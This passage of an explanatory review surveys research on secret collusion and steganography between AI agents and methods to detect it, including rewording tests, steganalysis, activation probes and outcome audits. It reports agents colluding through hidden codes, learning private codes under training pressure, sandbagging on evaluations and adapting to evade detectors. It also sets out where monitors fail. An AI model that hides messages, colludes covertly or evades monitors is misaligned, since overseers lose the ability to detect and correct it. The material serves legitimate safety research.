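A programmer who wants two apps to signal to each other has to write the rules into both. An analyst who reverse-engineers the apps can read those rules and may find distinctive text to search for in other apps, as Reardon and colleagues did with the kits from Baidu and Salmonads. If agents learn a code during training, nobody writes down its rules. They are spread through the models' numerical weights, along with everything else the models have learned.

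Schroeder de Witt points out that training can usually settle on any of many equally good codes. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten signals with ten meanings. Which one the agents learn may depend on random starting values or accidents of the training data, so an outsider who can't repeat the training generally can't predict it. A signature found in one version of an agent may also be useless for the next.

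Strange wording isn't a reliable sign of hidden content, because training can leave meaningless quirks in a model's text and a hidden message can sit in text that looks entirely normal. Anwar and colleagues quote a passage of odd reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it could be harmless or an attempt at encoding.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) explains why training might produce hidden communication that nobody wanted. It defines secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocent. Suppose an agent's score is J = g + h, where g measures how well it achieves its main goal and h reflects the conditions on how it may do so. Collusion raises g, but the developer lowers h if it catches the agents colluding.

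For instance, normal behaviour might earn 10 points and collusion 15, with a penalty of 8 for getting caught. The agents would then score 10 for behaving normally, 7 for colluding openly and 15 for colluding secretly. Training that favours high scores would favour secret collusion, even if the agents did not intend to deceive anyone.

Motwani and colleagues conclude that open collusion always scores lowest, but this is true only if the penalty is larger than the gain. With a penalty of 3 points, open collusion would score 12 and beat normal behaviour. Their model also assumes that the developer never catches secret collusion. If a monitor caught it with probability p, its average score would be 15 − 8p, which is below the 10 points for normal behaviour when p is more than 5/8. An imperfect monitor could remove the incentive in this example, but penalising only the cases it catches may train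 the agents to evade the monitor.

Motwani and colleagues tested models in 2024 and found limited steganographic abilities, though GPT-4 was markedly better than earlier models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden communication that arose during training. According to Anwar and colleagues, this communication emerged when models were trained against an overseer, without researchers prescribing a code. Schroeder de Witt describes the resulting codes as simple.

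Anwar and colleagues also describe a later experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in which a model learned to pass information to itself. The model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its summary. At first, it conveyed the information through the tone of the summary, which other models could also interpret. After much more training, it switched to a private code that helped it more than it helped the original, untrained model.

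Anwar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with data in which the correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality. They rewarded the model for using a positive or negative tone and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses. But its summaries were just as useful to an untrained copy, so the private code did not appear. The researchers attribute the different result to their model's ability and the stability of the training. This attempt suggests that private codes, though evidently possible, do not emerge reliably.

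*NEST* (February 2026) tested models that were explicitly told to hide their reasoning and given a method for doing so. It concluded that monitoring for this kind of hidden reasoning was not yet necessary, but found that models' basic ability to encode information was rising from one generation to the next, which is another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 refused the instruction, yet still produced some valid hidden content in 6 of 644 trials. Because the evaluation covers hiding on request, it provides little evidence about codes that models develop under training pressure.

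### Why a small leak can cause great harm

Schroeder de Witt's "strategic confinement problem" is that limiting the capacity of a hidden channel, which was Lampson's fallback, may not limit the harm. The argument starts from Lampson's example of a program that leaks a customer's data to the program's owner through the bill for its services. If the customer can check only whether the bill is roughly plausible, the customer can at best limit how many bits each bill carries and how many bills there are.

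If the program and its owner are agents that can reason about each other, the argument continues as follows:

1. Both agents know enough about the world to recognise which facts about the customer would be most damaging.
2. One of these facts may be a focal point, so each agent can expect the other to think of it without discussing it.
3. The bill then has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

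If that bit reveals whether a patient has HIV, it may do most of the harm that the whole medical record could do.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the connection between information and harm: the sender is not strategic, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same fact, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. A diagnosis shared by half of all patients contains one bit of information per patient, but one shared by 1% contains only about 0.08 bits on average, so the channel's capacity would have to be far lower to keep it hidden.

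Even that condition seems too weak, because a channel with half the necessary capacity could still expose some of the patients. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which amounts to closing it. Ordinary capacity limits still protect large secrets, such as photographs.

One objection is that this is merely compression. Schroeder de Witt accepts the description, but replies that the concern is which information the agents choose to keep. Another objection is that researchers already have ways to weigh leaks by their usefulness to an attacker. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work and claims only that researchers studying confinement have neglected the point. In the existing methods, the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker values, whereas capable agents may choose for themselves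 what to send.

A human attacker can give an ordinary program its strategy in advance. Soundcomber's developers, for example, designed it to reduce a recorded phone call to the 54 bits of a card number. This suggests a further objection to Schroeder de Witt's contrast between strategic agents and ordinary programs, which assumes that ordinary programs have no reason to prefer one part of a record to another. Unlike such programs, agents can choose a damaging fact that no developer anticipated.

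Schroeder de Witt doubts that more capable monitors will offset more capable agents, because better monitoring mainly reduces the amount of information that leaks, while better agents can do more with what remains. An overseer could pose as a colluding partner to see whether an agent responds, but this test fails if the agents can verify each other's identity. These are reasoned predictions, and the note contains no experiments of its own. Its evidence that agents can settle on the same fact includes the study by Aharon and colleagues. Models in that study often failed when the obvious answer depended on culture, as it can when agents must choose the fact that would hurt a person most.

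If the argument is right, Cachin's figures are more worrying. A monitor may need hundreds of messages to detect a slight statistical trace, but the agents may need only one to do the damage. Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends designing systems so that undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm, and giving agents incentives not to collude. The note also suggests controlling what agents know in common, but says it is unclear how to do this.

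### Defining hidden content by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues propose defining steganography by how much a message helps the agents that read it, rather than by how the message looks. Agents hide information to use it, so a hidden message should help an agent that can decode it more than one that can't. The definition compares the Receiver, which may know the code, with a trusted Sentinel of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both agents the same task, first without the message and then with it.

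Let U(task) be the best average score an agent can achieve without the message, and U(task, message) the best it can achieve with it. The message's usable information for that agent is

I = U(task, message) − U(task).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two agents:

Δ = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel.

In the interview example, the auditor could ask B and the Sentinel to identify applicants with a medical condition. Suppose each is right 50% of the time without A's notes. With the notes, B is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 55%. The notes raise B's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 5, a gap of 35 points. Dividing this gap by B's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.875, which means that the Sentinel misses seven-eighths of the accuracy B gains from the notes.

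This approach doesn't need a sample of innocent messages, and it can work even when ε is 0, because the auditor looks at what the agents do with the message. The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than how much of it there is, so a long hidden message may produce no gap if nobody can use it. A single bit can produce a large gap if it changes an important decision, which makes the definition sensitive to the small but damaging leaks that concern Schroeder de Witt, who co-wrote it.

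The measure also does not count a code as steganography if anyone can understand it. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, the untrained model learned at least as much from the summaries as the trained one, so the gap was not positive. The tone of the summaries therefore did not count as steganography, even though it conveyed information that the summaries were not supposed to mention openly. That tone would still be a problem for a company that wanted to keep nationality out of its loan decisions.

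Anwar and colleagues set three conditions for using the measure. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to both agents, observe their responses without causing real harm, and see the effects during the test. The last condition is hard to guarantee, because an agent could receive a hidden instruction and act on it weeks later.

The result also depends on which task the auditor chooses. If the auditor asked B and the Sentinel to predict which applicants had the best qualifications, the notes might help both equally, and the gap would be zero. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on known threats, but, as with XManDroid's policies, someone must first think of the threat.

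A Receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly on it, which Anwar and colleagues call sandbagging. They argue that sandbagging is harder here than in ordinary tests, because ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, and the Receiver would have to match the performance of a Sentinel it may know nothing about. But they acknowledge that models increasingly recognise evaluations, and they leave the problem open.

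A positive gap doesn't prove that the agents meant to hide anything. The Sentinel may be less capable than B, which the auditor can check by trying several stronger ones. Differences in background knowledge are harder to rule out. If A writes "same arrangements as last time", B may understand because it handled the previous interviews, while even a very capable Sentinel would not. Giving the Sentinel B's history would remove this advantage, but if the agents are using a code, the history might reveal that too.

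Finally, the measure works only when there is a message to test. The two bidding agents never send one, so the auditor has nothing to show a Sentinel, no matter how much the buyer overpays.

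## How can collusion be detected when the messages look innocent?

In 2012, Marforio and colleagues suggested a test that doesn't depend on finding the channel. Colluding apps should behave differently when they run together, because each then has a partner to communicate with. An analyst could run each app alone on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, then run two together and compare what they did and which parts of their code ran in each case. In principle, this could expose even the timing channel that TaintDroid and XManDroid missed.

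One drawback is the number of pairs. At one minute per pair, testing the 1.26 billion pairs in Blasco and colleagues' collection would take about 2,400 years. Marforio and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't scale and suggested prioritising popular apps. A short test could also miss apps that wait before acting, such as Yandex's, which waited about three days. Harmless apps may change their behaviour too. For example, a photo app may offer a new "Share" option because an email app is present.

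AI agents make the comparison harder in one way, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. But the software that runs an agent can save every prompt, so a tester can resend it many times with a single detail changed.

### Rewording a message to see who reacts

Suppose two AI agents selling in a market have agreed that a message beginning with S means "keep your price" and one beginning with L means "lower it". The first writes "Slow trading today", which everyone else reads as an ordinary remark. If a tester changes this to "Trading is quiet today", the ordinary meaning stays the same but the code disappears. The second seller may now act differently, while an agent that doesn't know the code has no reason to.

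Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, builds a test on this idea. ("Positive listening" means that one agent's message changes what another agent does.) The tester needs the prompts that the suspected partner received and a way to send edited versions to a fresh copy of its model. The tester doesn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of the code. The test has four steps:

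1. Have a language model reword one of the speaker's messages without changing its meaning.
2. Send the partner's saved prompt to its model several times with the original message, and several times with the reworded one.
3. Repeat this with an outsider, which is the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes.
4. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

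Let p(a) be the share of replies that choose action a after the original message, and q(a) the share after the reworded one. The change is

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

which is 0 if the two sets of replies have the same distribution and 1 if they have no action in common. For example, the partner might keep its price in nine of ten replies to the original message but in only two of ten replies to the reworded one, and lower it in the rest. The change is then ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. If the outsider's replies change by 0.1, the gap between the two is 0.6. Subtracting the outsider's change matters because a model may react to wording for reasons unrelated to a code. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference that randomness alone would produce, estimated by sending the unchanged prompt in two separate batches.

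The steganographic gap proposed by Anwar and colleagues also compares two readers, but it measures how much a message helps each with a task the auditor chooses. This test is instead based on what the partner does in its own task, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what the hidden message is about.

Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets, ten for each condition. Each market had three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek's v4-flash model. A script wrote the speaker's messages, so that the first letter had no connection with the meaning. For comparison, another language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

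| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets the message reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, speaker states its plan openly | −0.100 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.590 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agrees with it | 0.480 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.525 | 9 of 10 |

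The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets. The 95% intervals were well above zero wherever there was a code and included or ended at zero everywhere else. The message reader did not help, since it flagged fewer markets with the secret code than markets with no collusion. When it read only the speaker's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

The test can't detect a code that depends on what an agent chooses to mention. In the earlier interview example, agent A might reveal that an applicant has a medical condition by mentioning the applicant's punctuality. Any faithful rewording would still mention punctuality, so agent B would react the same way and the gap would be zero. A code that the model learned in training could also go undetected, because the outsider runs the same model and might be able to read the code. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs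 another company's model.

Scale is also a problem here. Denamganaï generated 7,360 replies to examine 160 messages in the later markets, and already knew which two sellers to test. A dependency graph could narrow the search to agents that exchange messages, but a large group might still have thousands of such pairs.

### Statistical signs visible from outside

A tester may not have the partner's prompts if another organisation runs the agent, as with the clinic and the mailing company. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, therefore proposes a detector that uses only the agents' visible messages, tool calls and timing, possibly for only some of the agents. Steganalysis is the search for statistical signs of hidden content without decoding it. The detector combines five signals:

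- whether an agent's output predicts an outcome that colluders would want to coordinate, such as which supplier wins a contract;
- whether the results depend on which agent is which, tested by shuffling the agents' identities many times;
- whether the wording differs statistically from ordinary messages in the same setting;
- whether the intervals between messages or actions form a pattern;
- whether the order or contents of tool calls are unusual.

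The first signal uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose two suppliers each win half the contracts, and one word in the first supplier's bid always reveals who will win. The word carries one bit of information about the winner. If the word is unrelated to the result, it carries zero bits.

A classifier turns the five signals into one score. To keep false alarms at 1%, the tester runs groups of agents known not to collude and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of those runs exceed. This works only if these runs resemble the ones the detector will later examine.

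Ghanem also designed a test in which an opponent tries to evade the detector. The opponent rewrites its code over several rounds, each time choosing the version with the lowest detector score that still carries enough information. It can use word choice, sentence structure, the selection of true facts, formatting, timing or tool calls. It knows how the detector works but hasn't seen the honest runs used to set the threshold.

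However, the paper has no results yet. Ghanem labels all the numbers in its tables as illustrative placeholders for future measurements, including those that show detection getting weaker as the opponent adapts. The paper therefore provides no evidence that the detector works, even against a code that never changes.

Its theoretical limit doesn't depend on those figures. If α is the false-alarm rate and ε is Cachin's measure of how far the visible behaviour differs from ordinary behaviour (here in natural units rather than bits), the share of collusive cases that any such detector catches is at most

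α + √(ε/2).

If a detector may wrongly flag at most 1% of innocent cases (α = 1%), and the relative entropy between innocent and colluding messages is 0.005 (ε = 0.005), it can't catch more than 6% of collusion cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to 3.5%.

Ghanem concludes that below a certain rate of hidden communication, detection from outside is no better than chance. This seems too strong as a general rule, because ε refers to everything the monitor sees, and slight traces add up over many messages. To collect those traces, the monitor has to recognise the same agents across sessions, and Ghanem identifies spreading a message over several sessions as a practical way to evade detection. Sessions would be even harder to link if the agents shared accounts, as they did in the case Anderson reported.

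### Reading the activations of several agents

A company that runs all the agents can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell colluding agents from honest ones by their activations. They also built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether the probe works in settings it wasn't trained on.

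The training examples came from committees of four agents. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. The researchers told two members that a major financial donor wanted the liver to go to the patient with the weaker medical case, and instructed them to argue for that patient and keep the donor's request secret. The two could plan privately before the discussion. The researchers wrote 50 such scenarios and kept the 36 in which both colluders coordinated and voted as planned.

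From these examples, the probe learned a direction d that separates the two kinds of agent. If z_j represents agent j's activations, the agent's score is s_j = z_j · d, and a higher score means that the agent looks more like a colluder. Rose and colleagues then compared five ways of judging the whole group:

- Peak suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
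- The asymmetry probe is a classifier that uses the deception split together with the scores' mean, range and variance.
- Sorted concatenation is a classifier that uses all four agents' activations, arranged in order of their scores.
- Activation alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0. The peak is 2.1 and the split is 1.9. If the scores were 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the peak would be the same but the split would be only 0.2. In the second case, something about the task may have raised everyone's score. Statistical theory doesn't identify one best rule, because nobody knows in advance how many agents are colluding or how strongly collusion affects their activations.

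The researchers tested the rules, without further training, on two kinds of new task. In the first, agents colluded in six unfamiliar settings, such as one where a programmer and a reviewer tried to get a security flaw past two colleagues. In the second, one blackjack player counted cards and hid the count in casual conversation, and a partner used it to decide how much to bet. The players invented a new code for each of 20 collusive runs, and the researchers included 20 honest runs for comparison.

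The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | New settings, best rule | New settings, worst rule | Hidden messages, best rule | Hidden messages, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
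| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

(GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion in only three of the six new settings.)

The best rule varied by model, and a company would have to choose one without knowing which would work best. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, activation alignment found the hidden messages almost perfectly, while deception split did worse than guessing.

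Language models that read the transcripts did much worse on the blackjack task. Even strong Claude models couldn't tell the collusive runs from the honest ones unless they had seen examples of this type of code. When Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committee data they had used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs. This comparison is fairer because the probes hadn't seen any blackjack codes either.

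The probes catch fewer collusive runs when the false-alarm rate must be low. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best rule caught only 38% of collusive runs in the new settings. On the blackjack task, activation alignment caught every collusive run at the same nominal rate. But that test had only 20 honest runs, too few to establish a rate that low, because the true rate could be as high as 14% and still produce no false alarms.

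Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents instead of four, hidden messages remained easy to detect, but the best result in the new settings fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

Combining evidence from several meetings of the same group might help detect collusion. Rose and colleagues describe a method in which the monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by a new number after each meeting. The monitor calculates these numbers so that, if the agents are honest, each averages no more than 1, whatever happened in earlier meetings. The probability that an honest group's total ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however many meetings the monitor checks. They haven't yet tested the method on their data.

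A more basic problem is that the probe may recognise agents told to collude, whether or not they do so. The colluders' prompts contained that instruction, and a model's activations reflect its whole prompt. The researchers varied the instructions and gave all four agents the same final question. They also trained a control probe on two random groups of honest agents, and it found no difference between them. That result rules out some errors in the procedure, but it can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of colluding.

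### Comparing the outcome with honest cooperation

An auditor can also ignore how the agents communicate and look at what they achieve. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for auditing agents that are supposed to work towards a common goal. In one test setting, agents representing software engineers each choose a task. The group scores points for finishing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points if an engineer lacks the right skills or two engineers choose the same task.

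Let F(x) be the group's score when the agents make the choices x. The coalition is a subset of at least two agents that may be colluding. If x* is the best set of choices and x̃ is the set that results from the coalition's behaviour, the coalition is Δ-collusive when

F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ.

If the best result is too hard to calculate, the auditor can instead use the result that the same kind of group reaches without collusion.

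A coalition might also benefit at the other agents' expense without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. For example, if the other agents could each have earned 4 more points and the members only 1 more, the advantage is 3.

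A test with simulated hospitals showed why both measures are needed. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without changing the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the hospitals did as well overall as in honest runs, but the coalition usually had an advantage. An auditor who checked only the overall result would have seen nothing wrong.

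In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, first without instructions to collude and then with an instruction to maximise the two agents' combined reward. Another language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with the public channel only | No instruction | Instruction to maximise joint reward |
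|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Messages' collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. The count for uninstructed agents is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. By the same calculation, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time, so the evidence for an effect of the instruction is much stronger.

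The private channel also gave the two agents an extra chance to communicate, which could have helped them even without secrecy. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other pairs of agents gained an advantage even though their messages looked innocent. An auditor who checked only messages or only actions would miss some cases.

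The method needs a score for the task and some knowledge of which agents might belong to the coalition. Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, and one group will always have the highest advantage, even if nobody colludes. An auditor who searched all 57 would need a stricter threshold than one who already suspected a particular pair. The tests covered only single decisions, so they don't show whether the method can detect a plan whose benefits come weeks later.

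This comparison is useful because it doesn't require any messages to examine. Nakamura and colleagues studied cooperative tasks, but the same comparison could apply to the two suppliers' agents that independently bid $50,000. An auditor who knew the suppliers' costs would see that the buyer had overpaid. But suppliers usually keep those costs secret, and a high price can have other causes.

### What each method requires

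| Method | Access needed | Evidence so far | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-outsider test | The partner's saved prompts and a copy of its model | Clear separation in one simulated market with a scripted code | The code lies in the choice of content, or the outsider knows it too |
| Black-box steganalysis | Visible messages, tool calls and timing | Theoretical limits, but no measurements | The code leaves too little trace or spreads over many sessions |
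| Activation probes | Internal activations of every agent | Near-perfect on hidden messages, weaker in other new settings | The probe recognises the instruction to collude rather than collusion |
| Outcome audit | Actions, a score for the task and a suspected coalition | Clear effect when instructed, uncertain when not | The score leaves out what the agents gain, or nobody knows whom to suspect |

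A company that runs its own agents could use all four methods. If the agents belong to different organisations, an outside auditor would usually be limited to steganalysis and the outcome audit, and only the outcome audit has experimental results. A model's provider could run activation probes on its customers' agents, but if a group used models from several providers, each provider would see only some of the members.

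### False alarms from ordinary teamwork

Agents that work together legitimately also send private messages, influence one another and obtain results that they couldn't obtain alone. Nakamura and colleagues recorded one message on the private channel in which an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. If the message helped the pair more than the other agents, the audit would count that as an advantage, even though a manager would approve of the message.

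Statistical dependence has innocent explanations too. A supplier with low costs might describe its bids as "competitive" and also win most contracts. The word would predict the winner without being a signal, and shuffling the suppliers' identities would show that identity matters. Ghanem's detector could learn to ignore such patterns if they also appeared in the honest runs that set its threshold, but honest groups differ between workplaces.

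Partners may also develop harmless abbreviations. If two agents use "P2" for an urgent repair, a rewording model that doesn't know the abbreviation might remove it, and only the partner would react to the change. Denamganaï leaves the effect of such shorthand to future work. The honest committees in NARCBench had no private channel, so they provide no evidence about agents that talk confidentially for good reasons.

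All these errors matter more when collusion is rare. In the new settings, the probes caught 38% of collusive runs and flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were collusive, fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct.

### Instructed and spontaneous collusion

Researchers usually tell agents to collude because this identifies the runs that should trigger an alarm. But agents that collude without instructions may behave differently. They may have no private plan, no agreed code and nothing in their prompts that a probe could recognise.

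Rose and colleagues tested their probes on an experiment designed by other researchers, in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending each other enough information to check the work properly, but they sometimes accepted it anyway. The researchers classified 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The agents' explanations of their decisions mentioned the collusion in only 2 of those rounds.

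| Rule | AUROC on spontaneous collusion |
|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.50 |
| Peak suspicion | 0.49 |

The three rules that rely entirely on the agents' scores did no better than guessing. This supports the suspicion that the probe partly detects the instruction to collude. But mislabelled rounds may also explain the result, because Rose and colleagues don't know whether these agents colluded deliberately or judged the work badly. If some of the 229 rounds were honest mistakes, even a perfect detector would appear to fail on them.

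The market experiment has the opposite problem. Denamganaï classified markets without special instructions as free of collusion, but sellers in them openly discussed minimum prices, which is why the message reader flagged nine out of ten of these markets. Rivals who discuss minimum prices may well be colluding in the ordinary sense, so some of the flags counted as false alarms could have been correct.

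### Agents that learn to evade a detector

A detector that works today may stop working if developers penalise agents whenever it raises an alarm, as Motwani and colleagues' model of incentives suggests. The experiments described here provide little evidence on this. Denamganaï assumes that the colluders neither know about the test nor adapt to it. Ghanem's opponent does adapt, but only by rewriting its code during the test, and Ghanem's results are still placeholders.

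In a small test of a weaker challenge, Rose and colleagues told Qwen3 agents that someone was evaluating them. The agents still colluded, and four of the five rules became slightly less accurate. Deception split fell from an average of 0.89 to 0.82 over the new tasks. They also cite a study by Das and colleagues, which found that when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, the probes could still largely rank them above honest ones, but the share caught at a fixed threshold sometimes dropped sharply. This drop matters in practice because a company has to set its threshold before it knows how the agents will respond. Neither test shows what would happen if training rewarded agents for changing their activations.

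Agents could evade the partner-outsider test by hiding their code in a message's content instead of its wording. Evading an outcome audit would be harder, because they would have to give up some of the advantage it measures or find a benefit the score doesn't include. Outcome audits may therefore remain more reliable than the other methods under training, provided that the score covers most of what the agents could gain.

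Developers could also keep one detector out of training and use it only for audits, so the agents never receive a penalty for triggering it. This would remove the direct pressure to evade it, but it wouldn't keep the method secret. Rose and colleagues warn that models can learn about published safety research from their training data or by searching the web.
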